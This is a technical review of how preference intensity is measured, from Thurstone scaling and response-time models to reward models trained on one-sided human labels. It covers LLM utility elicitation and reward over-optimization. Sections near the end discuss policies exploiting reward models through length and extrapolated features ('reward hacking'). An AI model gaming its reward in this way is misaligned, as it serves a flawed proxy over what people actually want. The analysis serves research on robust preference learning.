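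In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan represented various kinds of irrational planning as changes to the equation that defines optimal behaviour, and examined what an observer could infer about the reward from each. An irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one if the observer models the irrationality correctly.

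A patient person will always walk past a small prize to reach a larger one, so their choices show only which prize is larger. For a short-sighted person, each extra step might halve the value of a prize. If this person will walk one extra step for the larger prize but not two, the larger prize must be worth between two and four times as much as the smaller one.

The inference requires knowing the halving rule. An observer who thought that each step removed only a tenth of the value would conclude from the same walk that the larger prize was worth between 1.11 and 1.23 times as much. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and relying on the prior.

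### Scales from language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like, and the larger models answer very consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used repeated questions to look for values in 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the two options in both orders.

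They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Giving each outcome its own variance relaxes the assumption of equal noise, since a model's answers may vary more for some outcomes than for others. But it doesn't help measure the gap between two outcomes when every answer favours the same one. A gap of 3 with both standard deviations at 1 predicts the same proportion as a gap of 0.3 with both at 0.1, so only comparisons with other outcomes can distinguish them. If a pair is presented ten times in each order and all twenty answers agree, the 95 per cent lower bound on the proportion is .86, or 1.08 probits.

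The description of the fitting procedure includes no special rule for unanimous pairs, but the procedure does favour pairs on which the model's answers are likely to be split. After a first round of random pairs, it picks new ones from outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. This should produce more informative answers, although Hamilton and Tawn found that choosing close matches can stretch a scale. An optional last step instead adds one-sided results that come from the scale itself. The researcher invents answers for pairs the model was never shown, wherever the fitted scale predicts the result with high enough confidence, and then refits the scale.

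Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more decisive, and took this as a sign that these models have preferences over a wider range of outcomes. The models' choices also became more consistent. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent, which is good evidence of an order. But decisiveness can come from larger gaps or from less noise, as with Anna and Ben, and more decisive answers leave fewer divided pairs from which to estimate the gaps.

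The main test of the scale also concerns order. Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities predicted which option a model would prefer in pairs held back from the fit, and accuracy rose with the models' capability. The formula predicts x over y whenever μ(x) is greater than μ(y), whatever the variances, so replacing utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 1,000 would not change the accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues note that a set of preferences fixes a utility function only up to order-preserving changes.

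Some of its other results do use the distances. For gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, Mazeika and colleagues compared the gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two agreed more closely in more capable models. This is the best evidence in the paper that the distances mean something, because squaring the utilities or applying another nonlinear transformation would normally spoil the agreement. The test is not very strict, because any sensible chooser will place a gamble between its best and worst prizes, which limits the possible error.

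The paper's best-known finding was an exchange rate: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared willing to give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In itself, an exchange rate doesn't require intensity. It is the point at which a chooser is indifferent, and any order-preserving change to the scale keeps equal utilities equal. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated it from a curve fitted to the distances:

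U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If the slope a is small, a slight change in utility makes a large difference to N. With a slope of 0.2, for example, a shift of 0.46 multiplies the exchange rate by ten. They discarded any curve with a mean squared error above 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22. At the same slope, an error of that size would change the rate by a factor of three.

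Critics who discussed the paper online thought that forced choices and two fitted curves were weak support for a claim about what a model would sacrifice. Some pointed out that an option's position often influenced the choice more than its content did. In one example, GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and always chose the car over $1,000, but when the amount was $3,000, it picked whichever option came first.

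Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference, so they average the two orders. As evidence, they show that averaging gives a scale that predicts other choices better. Their interpretation is plausible, and it also shows how a chooser with no randomness can produce a proportion of one half. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus to whichever option comes first. Across both orders, it will choose the better option every time if the gap in value is larger than the bonus, and half the time if it is smaller. The answers then show whether the gap exceeds the bonus but nothing finer, much like an "equal" button. One critic proposed treating position as part of the outcome, so that researchers could calculate how many lives the first position was worth to the model.

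A language model also has an adjustable noise scale, its temperature, which divides the log-odds between possible answers before the model picks one at random. If a model chooses A over B with log-odds of 2 at temperature 1, it picks A 88 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the log-odds are 4 and it picks A 98 per cent of the time, and at temperature zero it always picks A. The log-odds double and then become infinite without any change in the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted at different temperatures had a correlation above .99. This shows that the pattern of utilities was stable, but a correlation would not detect a stretched scale.

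Another participant in the online discussion defended the method, arguing that position is only one of many influences that the variances absorb. The research team replied to the critics, reporting that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, and agreed that a model has no single utility function. The amount of reasoning may therefore change the order of a model's preferences as well as their apparent size.

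In the paper's final experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to choose as a citizens' assembly would, using another language model to play six citizens for each question. The share of the six who voted for an option became the small model's target probability of choosing it. They believe these shares capture fine differences in the assembly's values. However, a unanimous vote sets the target at 1 whether the citizens care a great deal or hardly at all, and with six votes, unanimity rules out only underlying proportions below about .61.

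## Since 2000: measuring intensity with evidence other than choice frequencies

Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer reported in 1967 that adults rarely make a mistake about which of two digits is larger, but take longer to decide between 5 and 6 than between 2 and 9. Decision times can therefore vary with the gap even when the choices don't. An experimenter can also ask people which of two differences is larger, or find out what they would give up to get the better option. Any of these methods can give a finite gap to a pair for which the choices are unanimous, but only with an assumption that the choices can't confirm.

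### Why larger gaps give faster decisions

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a chooser accumulates evidence for one option over the other. The running total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap g, while random noise pushes it up and down. The chooser decides when the total reaches +h or −h. This barrier h represents caution, since someone with a high barrier waits for more evidence, decides more slowly and makes fewer mistakes. With the noise set to 1, the simplest version gives

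P(better option) = σ(2hg)

average decision time = h · tanh(hg) / g

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again. In the second, tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The table uses a barrier of 1 and measures time in units of the average time it takes to decide between two equally good options.

| Gap | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
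| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 0.10 |

In any realistic experiment the last two pairs would both be unanimous, but people would decide twice as fast about the second. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turn this into an estimate. They score each choice +1 or −1, so that the average choice is tanh(hg), and divide:

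g / h = average choice / average decision time

For a unanimous pair, the average choice is 1, so the estimate is 1 divided by the average time. Thirty unanimous answers with an average time of 0.20 give a gap of 5, and thirty with an average of 0.10 give a gap of 10. If the model is right, the standard errors are about 0.4 and 0.6. The half-count rule would put both gaps at 4.11 logits.

The formula works even for a chooser who makes no errors. Changing the amount of noise multiplies the average choice and the average time by the same factor, which cancels. With no noise, the total rises steadily to the barrier in time h/g, so doubling the gap halves the time. The ratio of two gaps can therefore be calculated from one person's times, even though their error-free choices don't determine it.

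Caution now sets the unit, as the noise scale did before. If Ben's barrier is twice Anna's, the formula makes his gaps look half as large as they are relative to hers. Choice frequencies are misleading in the opposite direction, because a higher barrier makes his choices more consistent. Khai Xiang Chiong and colleagues used a formula that combines the two:

g = √( ½ · logit of the proportion · average choice / average time )

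The barrier cancels out, but the logit is infinite for a unanimous pair, so an analyst comparing two people's unanimous answers still needs other evidence of how cautious each person is.

### Times without a particular curve

The drift-diffusion model specifies exactly how decision time falls as the gap in value between the options grows. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) assumes much less. It keeps Thurstone's idea that a momentary difference in value decides each choice, and adds only that larger differences, in either direction, produce faster decisions.

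Their first theorem holds for noise of any shape. If people have chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline, then A's average value is at least as high as B's. This is because the choices made before a deadline are those with momentary differences above a certain size. Differences above any such size therefore favour A at least as often as B, so the average can't favour B.

A simple majority doesn't guarantee this. In an example from the paper, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the certain payment 60 per cent of the time. The gamble still has a slightly higher value to them on average, because when they prefer it, they sometimes do so by a large margin. The fastest choices would all be for the gamble, so the theorem's condition fails and the analyst draws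 no conclusion from the majority.

That theorem concerns only order. To compare gaps, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric and use a particular percentile of the response times. If people choose A over B in 90 per cent of trials, they use the time that separates the fastest ninth of the A choices from the rest. That time corresponds to a momentary difference of exactly twice the gap, so a shorter time means a larger gap. But the percentile is calculated from the error rate, so at 999 choices in 1,000 it depends on the single fastest answer, and with no errors it doesn't exist. The theorems assume that people sometimes choose each option, which excludes unanimous pairs.

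Another percentile from the same paper remains usable as errors become rare. It is the time by which A has received half of all the answers, which is close to the median response time when the pair is nearly unanimous. If the noise is symmetric, the median momentary difference equals the gap, so of two nearly unanimous pairs, the one with the shorter median time has the larger gap.

The third theorem predicts choices between options that people have not yet been asked to compare. Suppose that people almost always choose both A and B over C. Half of the choices of B over C take less than 1.2 seconds, as do 80 per cent of the choices of A over C. If the noise is the same for every pair, people should choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, because 1.2 seconds corresponds to B's gap over C, and A's momentary advantage over C exceeds that gap on 80 per cent of occasions. The two nearly unanimous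 pairs therefore give a finite gap between A and B, 0.84 as a probit, which an experimenter can check by asking people to choose between A and B.

The prediction fails if something other than value, such as a shorter description, makes choices of A faster. *Response time and utility* (2017) sets out conditions that choices and response times must satisfy if response time depends only on the gap in value, so an analyst can partly test that assumption.

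### Ranking people who choose alike

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether response times can distinguish between people who give the same answer. In one experiment, all 61 participants were first asked whether they would accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Of the 44 who refused, those who did so faster tended to be more averse to losses, judging by all 30 of their choices (rank correlation .43). Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was .41, but with so few people this could be due to chance.

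Konovalov and Krajbich then used three larger sets of choices, in which 39 people chose whether to gamble, 41 chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and 30 chose how to divide money with a stranger. For each task, they picked between 4 and 10 questions on which most people agreed, and kept only the participants who had given the usual answer. They compared each person's median time to answer those questions with the preference estimated from all their choices.

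| Preference | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to losses | 19 | .50 |
| Impatience | 25 | .59 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 26 | .50 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 20 | .84 |

The correlations show that times contain information where the choices contain almost none. But the correlations are imprecise. With 19 people, a correlation of .50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly .06 to .78. They also show only how well the times rank people, not how well the times measure the gaps between them.

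People reversed slow decisions more often, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. When they faced the same gamble twice, the median time for the first decision was 2.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.40 seconds if they repeated it. Konovalov and Krajbich also found that quick decisions occur at gaps of every size, whereas very slow ones occur almost only when the options are nearly equal. Slow answers on a unanimous pair are therefore fairly good evidence of a small gap, but one fast answer gives little information about the gap's size.

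They warn that response times also depend on the complexity of the question, the stakes and practice. A person who follows a habit or a simple rule may answer quickly whatever the gap between the options. Some researchers interpret a slow response as a sign of careful thought, and others as a sign of indifference. Most of the decisions in these experiments took one to three seconds, so the results may not apply to judgments that require reading.

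### Times in preference learning

Li and colleagues used their formula in a linear bandit problem, where a system has limited time to ask questions and must find the option a person likes best. The value of each option is a weighted sum of its features, so every answer helps to estimate the same few weights. Their example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices reveal little about which products they almost bought, but customers may hesitate longer before skipping those.

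In simulations with 50 questions each, the system that used only choices got better at finding the best option as preferences grew stronger, and then got worse. Adding decision times reduced errors most for strong preferences, and for weak ones it helped little but did no harm. Li and colleagues then fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three earlier experiments and simulated their answers, and decision times again consistently reduced errors.

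Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, calculated how the gain depends on the size of the rewards. With choices alone, the error grows exponentially. With times it grows only polynomially. For a single pair with a barrier of 1, their variance formulas show how many answers without times would be as informative as one answer with a time:

| Gap | Answers without times |
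|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 5 | about 1,100 |

The gain is therefore largest for the pairs that choice frequencies measure worst. But the formulas assume that the drift-diffusion model is correct. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on a collection of about 500,000 generated images, using this model to simulate both the choices and the response times, and an existing image-scoring network as the true reward. The method had lower error than training on choices alone, which shows that it works when its assumptions hold.

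Real response times also include the time a person needs to take in the options and press a button. In the earlier example, decision times of 0.20 and 0.10 gave gaps of 5 and 10. If each response includes another 0.30 of this extra time and the analyst doesn't subtract it, the estimates become 2 and 2.5, making the second gap only a quarter larger than the first instead of twice as large. Li and colleagues found that leaving the extra time in made little difference, but they tested whether the system picked the best option, which it can do even if the estimated gaps are badly distorted.

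Sawarni and colleagues designed their training loss so that small errors in the expected times have almost no effect on the estimated rewards, but reading time could cause large errors. An annotator who compares two 200-word responses at 240 words a minute spends 100 seconds reading, and ordinary variation in reading speed could easily hide a one-second difference in decision time.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the response times, and compare them only within groups of similar comparisons, such as one annotator's answers or comparisons of similarly complex texts. The network learns to give larger gaps to the comparisons that were answered faster. Grouping by annotator removes stable differences in speed between annotators, and using only the order avoids assuming a particular curve relating time to strength of preference. In tests with simulated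 times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Shuffling the times removed this advantage, so it came from the times. The language-model experiment used agreement between annotators instead of response times as the sign of strength, so it doesn't show whether real reading and decision times would help.

Their training loss uses a ranking version of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so without regularization, the gaps still go to infinity if the network can satisfy every ranking at once.

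### Asking which difference is larger

An experimenter can also ask about intensity directly. In 2003, Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced maximum likelihood difference scaling, in which a judge sees two pairs and picks the one whose members differ more.

Take four photographs, A to D, in order of increasing sharpness, and suppose that every simple choice between them is unanimous. Put A at 0 and D at 1, and let b and c be the values of B and C. The choices show only that 0 < b < c < 1. Now the judge answers two more questions:

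- B and C differ more than A and B, so c − b > b, which means that c is more than twice b.
- C and D differ more than A and C, so 1 − c > c, which means that c is below one half.

So b is below one quarter. The sharpest photograph is further from C than C is from A, which none of the simple choices indicated. If all correctly ordered combinations of b and c were equally plausible beforehand, these two answers rule out seven-eighths of them.

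The judge may sometimes err when two differences are nearly equal. Maloney and Yang's method assumes that these errors follow a normal curve and estimates their size together with the scale. If the judge makes no errors even on these comparisons, any values in the remaining range fit equally well, but more photographs narrow the range. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking the comparisons by strength determines the values except for the zero point and the unit.

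The method assumes that differences add up along a line. Suppose A, B, C and D, E, F are each in increasing order. If A and B differ more than D and E, and B and C differ more than E and F, then A and C must differ more than D and F. An experimenter can test this, but judges who compare ratios instead of differences would also pass the test, and the analyst would then recover the logarithms of the values without knowing it.

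Some developers collect training margins for reward models by asking people to label each preference "slightly better" or "much better". This is quicker than asking which of two differences is larger, but it requires the labels to mean the same thing to everyone, and one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Comparing differences doesn't require such labels.

### Prices and lotteries

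Suppose Anna always prefers photograph A to photograph B when both are free. The experimenter raises the price of A until she switches to B. If she switches at £10, she values A £10 more than B, regardless of how consistently she chooses A when both are free. Ben might switch at £100 because he cares more about sharpness, or because he is richer and £100 matters less to him. We can use prices to compare the strength of one person's preferences if each extra pound matters about equally to that person, but to compare two people's preferences, we also need to know how much money matters to each of them.

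Waiting can serve as a price too. In Konovalov and Krajbich's model, money that arrives after D days is worth its amount divided by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. Someone who is indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days has a k of .02. (The paper prints .0125, which doesn't solve its own equation.)

Lotteries need no money. Suppose that someone always prefers A to B and B to C. The experimenter offers B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, and changes q until the person switches. According to expected utility theory, the two offers then have equal value:

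u(B) = q · u(A) + (1 − q) · u(C)

If the switch comes at q = .8, B lies four-fifths of the way from C to A, so the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B. This method works best with a perfectly consistent chooser, because errors only make the switching point harder to find. From each of such a chooser's answers, the experimenter learns whether the switching point is above or below the current q, and seven well-chosen questions narrow it to a range of less than .01.

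But a switching point may also reflect feelings about risk. Konovalov and Krajbich's 61 participants had an average loss aversion of about 2.5, which means a typical participant would risk losing $10 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $25. Two explanations fit the same choices. Losing $10 may feel two and a half times as bad as winning $10 feels good, in which case the choices measure intensity, or the participant may simply dislike gambles that can leave them worse off.

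## 2017 to 2026: reward models trained on one-sided labels

Response times, prices and lotteries take extra effort to collect, so developers who train reward models mostly rely on plain choices, often a single choice per pair. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. When a pair has only one label, the proportion of annotators who prefer the marked response is always 1, whether that response is far better or the annotator could hardly decide.

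Classical scaling methods could do little with such data because they estimate a separate value for each response, and most responses appear in only one or two comparisons. A reward model scores responses by their features, so thousands of different pairs can help estimate how much people value, say, a clear explanation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors compared one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A network gave each moment of a clip a reward, and the Bradley–Terry model turned the difference between two clips' total rewards into the probability of choosing one over the other. The clip a contractor preferred got a label of 1, or each clip got one half if the contractor called them equally good. A second network, the policy, learned to act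 to maximize this reward. Reward models for language models work in much the same way but score whole responses. The network is typically a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

### A push that never reaches zero

For each labelled pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(gap)

where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Added up over all the pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so the training is maximum likelihood. Each step pushes the gap upwards by an amount proportional to σ(−gap), the probability that the model still gives to the opposite answer.

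The table follows a lone pair whose gap can move freely. At each step, the gap grows by a tenth of the push.

| Gap | Predicted probability | Loss | Push | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | 0.693 | .50 | 0 |
| 1 | .73 | 0.313 | .27 | 27 |
| 2 | .88 | 0.127 | .12 | 84 |
| 5 | .993 | 0.0067 | .0067 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | .99995 | 0.000045 | .000045 | about 220,000 |

The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the gap grows until training stops. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to the gap. Real optimizers rescale their steps, so these step counts are only illustrative. But the final gap of a lone pair always depends on how long training lasts.

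This is the same complete separation that occurs in logistic regression. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that it occurs in a simplified reward model where only the last layer is trained and every response is one token long, so the weights of that layer can grow without limit.

In a full network the growth can happen in other layers. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the size of the last layer's weights stayed close to its starting value during training, while the distance between the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew. The size of the gradient on the last layer is σ(−gap) multiplied by this distance, so for a given gap, pairs with more different representations change that layer's weights more. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats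 this as a bias in the loss and proposes a normalization to correct it.

### What limits the gap

Most pairs share features with other pairs. Suppose the responses in each of 100 pairs differ only in that one cites one more source. If annotators choose the response with the extra source 80 times, the best weight for a source is ln(80/20), or 1.39. The 20 contrary labels come from different pairs, but they limit the weight just as contrary labels on a single pair would. If all 100 labels favour the extra source, no finite weight is best.

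Contrary labels help less when the network can fit each one separately. A large network may give a large weight to some accidental detail of wording in each of the 20 exceptions, and so fit all 100 labels. The data are then separable again, even though people disagreed.

Developers therefore also limit the weights directly. Christiano and colleagues penalized the squared weights and held back about 37 per cent of the comparisons. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. The penalty works like the normal priors of classical scaling, except that it applies to the network's weights and its effect on any particular gap is hard to predict.

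The simplest limit is to stop training early. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) use an example with three options, whose true values are 1, 0 and 0, to explain why this helps. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, training to convergence puts it infinitely far above option 1, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward always chooses option 3 instead of option 1, the best option.

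After a single training step from equal scores, however, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of their thousand comparisons, its lead over option 3 is 464 units if it also wins their one comparison and 460 if it loses, so the result of that one comparison no longer changes which option scores highest. But the leads are still wrong, because option 1's lead over option 2 is about 925 units, twice its lead over option 3, although the two true leads are equal.

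### From one extra source to a gap of 30

Sharing features lets a reward model score responses that nobody has compared, but it also carries the error from labelled pairs to new ones. The example of the cited sources shows how this happens:

1. In every labelled pair, the chosen response cites one more source than the rejected one.
2. No label opposes a larger weight, so the weight grows until training stops. Suppose it has reached 3, which predicts the labelled choices with a probability of .95.
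3. The policy writes a response with ten more sources than the alternative. The reward model puts the two 30 logits apart, which means odds of about ten trillion to one.
4. No annotator ever compared responses that differed by more than one source. People might find ten extra sources useless or annoying.

Contrary labels reduce this error but don't remove it. With the 80 to 20 split, the weight is 1.39, so ten extra sources produce a gap of 13.9, which is still odds of about a million to one. The weight is accurate for one extra source, but the model adds the same amount for every further source. A neural network isn't restricted to straight lines, but where it has no data, nothing forces its output to level off.

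*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same problem in a linear model, where the learned reward is wrong only in directions that the training data don't cover. Its remedy is pessimism, which lowers the reward of unfamiliar responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead estimates which words are likely to come next in the reward model's training data and penalizes the policy during training for choosing unlikely ones, without changing the values of familiar responses.

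Length is one feature that reward models can weight too heavily. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of .488 between length and reward for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The paper's own model, which splits the reward into a few components and tracks their uncertainty, reduces the correlation to .123. The lower correlation shows less reliance on length, but it doesn't show how large any gap in reward should be.

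Developers can also use ties to correct a particular weight. If two responses are equally good but one cites more sources, a label of one half counts as half a win and half a loss for the extra sources, which pushes their weight towards zero. With 100 one-sided labels and ten such ties, the best weight is ln(105/5), or 3.04. Without the ties, it would be infinite. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tested ways to select the most useful ties on simulated data with a small neural reward model. On a test designed to expose misleading features, training with 500 selected ties gave about 7.5 percentage points more accuracy than training with 500 unselected ties. It also gave higher accuracy than training with 1,500 unselected ties.

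### Random answers and smoothed labels

Christiano and colleagues added one more adjustment, because people sometimes answer wrongly however large the difference is. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

P = 0.9 · σ(gap) + 0.05

P can never exceed .95. The assumption is sensible, but a one-sided label still has no finite best gap, because P keeps rising towards .95 as the gap grows.

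Label smoothing has a different effect. With a smoothing rate e, the label for the chosen response becomes 1 − e and the label for the rejected one becomes e. The loss is then

−(1 − e) · ln σ(gap) − e · ln σ(−gap)

and it is smallest when σ(gap) = 1 − e. The best gap is therefore ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.94 for a rate of .05 and 4.60 for a rate of .01. Beyond that point the push is negative and pulls the rewards back together.

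| Gap | Push, plain loss | Push, 10% random answers | Push, smoothing at .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .450 | .450 |
| 2 | .119 | .112 | .069 |
| 4 | .018 | .017 | −.032 |
| 6 | .0025 | .0023 | −.048 |

Although both remedies have a limit of .95, the random-answer column is almost the same as the plain one. The random-answer assumption changes the effect of a contrary label. If the gap is 5 and an annotator chooses the other response, the plain loss pushes the gap down with a force of .99, compared with only .11 in Christiano and colleagues' version. The weaker force protects the rewards against annotators' mistakes, but it also lets gaps grow when some annotators disagree. A pair that splits 97 to 3 has a gap of 3.48 under the plain model. If 10 per cent of answers are random, even an infinite gap predicts only a 95 to 5 split, so the best-fitting gap for 97 to 3 is infinite.

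Label smoothing limits the score gap, but it gives narrow and overwhelming preferences the same target, and it limits the gap only for pairs in the training data. With a smoothing rate of .05, the weight for one extra source settles at 2.94, so a response with ten extra sources still scores 29.4 logits higher.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also treats preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a failure. It adds a penalty for moving far from a prior and proves that each pair then has a unique finite optimum. As with the classical corrections, the estimate from a single label depends mainly on the prior.

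### Labels that change during training

Zhu and colleagues smooth each label by an amount that depends on the data. After every pass through the data, they mix the old label with the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(gap)

If β is .7, the old label is 1 and the model predicts .6, the new label is .72. Suppose the reward model learns with step size α. When a pair appears many times in the data, its gap grows before its label has changed much, so the gap comes close to the value the data support. When a pair appears only once, its label falls towards one half before its gap has grown.

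For a unanimous pair we can work out where this ends. Take n comparisons of two options whose scores can move freely and start equal. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, the gap then rises by αn times the difference between label and prediction, and the label falls by β times the same difference. Both stop when the label equals the prediction, which gives

gap = (αn/β) · σ(−gap)

This is the equation for a normal prior on the gap with variance α/β. If αn/β is 1, the gap ends at 0.40, and if it is 30, the gap ends at 2.43. The gap doesn't settle at zero for unanimous pairs, although Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives zero as the only resting point. For these pairs, data smoothing amounts to a familiar kind of regularization, and the ratio of the two step sizes sets its strength.

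Zhu and colleagues tested data smoothing on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. So that the true reward would be known, they replaced the human labels with random choices from a Bradley–Terry model based on a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the ordinary loss, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data, but with data smoothing it continued to fall. Measured by the true reward, a policy trained on the ordinary reward model began to get worse after a few thousand steps, while a policy trained on the smoothed one kept improving.

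In a smaller simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, they also tried pessimism, which lowers each option's reward by an amount that depends on how rarely the option appears in the data. This didn't prevent overfitting, and they suggest the reason may be that the rewards had no upper limit. Subtracting a finite amount can't correct an infinite reward. The simulation used only one random seed, and its results depend heavily on which comparisons occur.

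### Graded labels and repeated votes

Graded labels add information about the intensity of preferences, whereas the remedies so far only keep gaps moderate. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward models predicted the preferred response most accurately for pairs labeled "significantly better" and less accurately as the grade weakened. The grades therefore contain information about the size of the gap that the choice alone does not.

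A training loss can use such grades as margins. If m is the margin for a pair's grade, the loss becomes −ln σ(gap − m), and the push becomes σ(m − gap). The push is still above zero at every gap, so a lone pair still has no finite best gap. But margins can preserve differences between the gaps of different grades while all the gaps keep growing. In the calculation with free gaps, when a pair with no margin has reached 5, a pair with a margin of 1 has reached 5.99. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) adjusts the margins during training, on the grounds that the standard loss treats all pairs alike, however much the responses differ in quality.

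Repeated votes give some pairs a finite gap. If two of three annotators prefer a response, its label is .67 and the best-fitting gap is 0.69. If all three prefer it, the label is 1 and the best-fitting gap is infinite again, even though three unanimous votes show only that the underlying proportion is above .37.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that voters are divided on many pairs in recent datasets with several votes per pair. The usual practice of keeping only the majority choice turns these divided pairs back into one-sided ones. Fang and colleagues use the vote shares instead, but they point out that the Bradley–Terry model can still express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. It therefore can't distinguish two responses of similar quality from a good response and a bad one that divide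 people for other reasons.

Fang and colleagues' model gives each response an average reward and a spread, as Thurstone's general model does. Choices alone can't fix the unit of this scale, so they add two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response exceeds the low threshold 97.7 per cent of the time and the high threshold half the time, its average and spread must both be 1. If it still exceeds the high threshold half the time but the low one only 69.1 per cent of the time, its average is still 1 but its spread is 4.

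With these labels, the model did better than the alternatives on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the unit of the scale depends on those systems. The labels can also be one-sided. If every label for one kind of response lies above both thresholds, the labels set no upper limit on that kind's average.

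### Penalties on the rewards

Hong and colleagues add a penalty on the rewards themselves. For each batch of training pairs, they average the rewards of all the chosen and rejected responses and add

λ · (average reward)²

to the loss, where λ sets the strength. They describe this as a way to control extreme rewards. By this formula, though, a chosen response at +50 and a rejected one at −50 average to zero and cost nothing, so the penalty doesn't limit the gap between them. It mainly discourages pairs in which both rewards are high or both are low. The gradient that they print does push each reward towards zero, but it belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards.

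*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, has a similar term in one of its losses. The term penalizes the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, so it also doesn't limit the gap between them. A second penalty in the same loss does limit the gap, by keeping the network's weights near their starting values.

The experiments show an effect, whatever its mechanism. Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the penalty on about 80,000 pairs and compared its accuracy on RM-Bench with that of a publicly available model trained without it.

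| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty improves accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 percentage points and reduces it on easy ones by 6.5, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Hong and colleagues emphasize the hard pairs because accuracy on them is the best predictor of how well a policy performs. They trained two small policies, and the one that used the penalty won 9.02 per cent of comparisons in the AlpacaEval test, against 8.41 per cent for the other. They call this a 7 per cent increase, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points. The effect on length was clearer, with the average response falling from 2,180 to 1,337.

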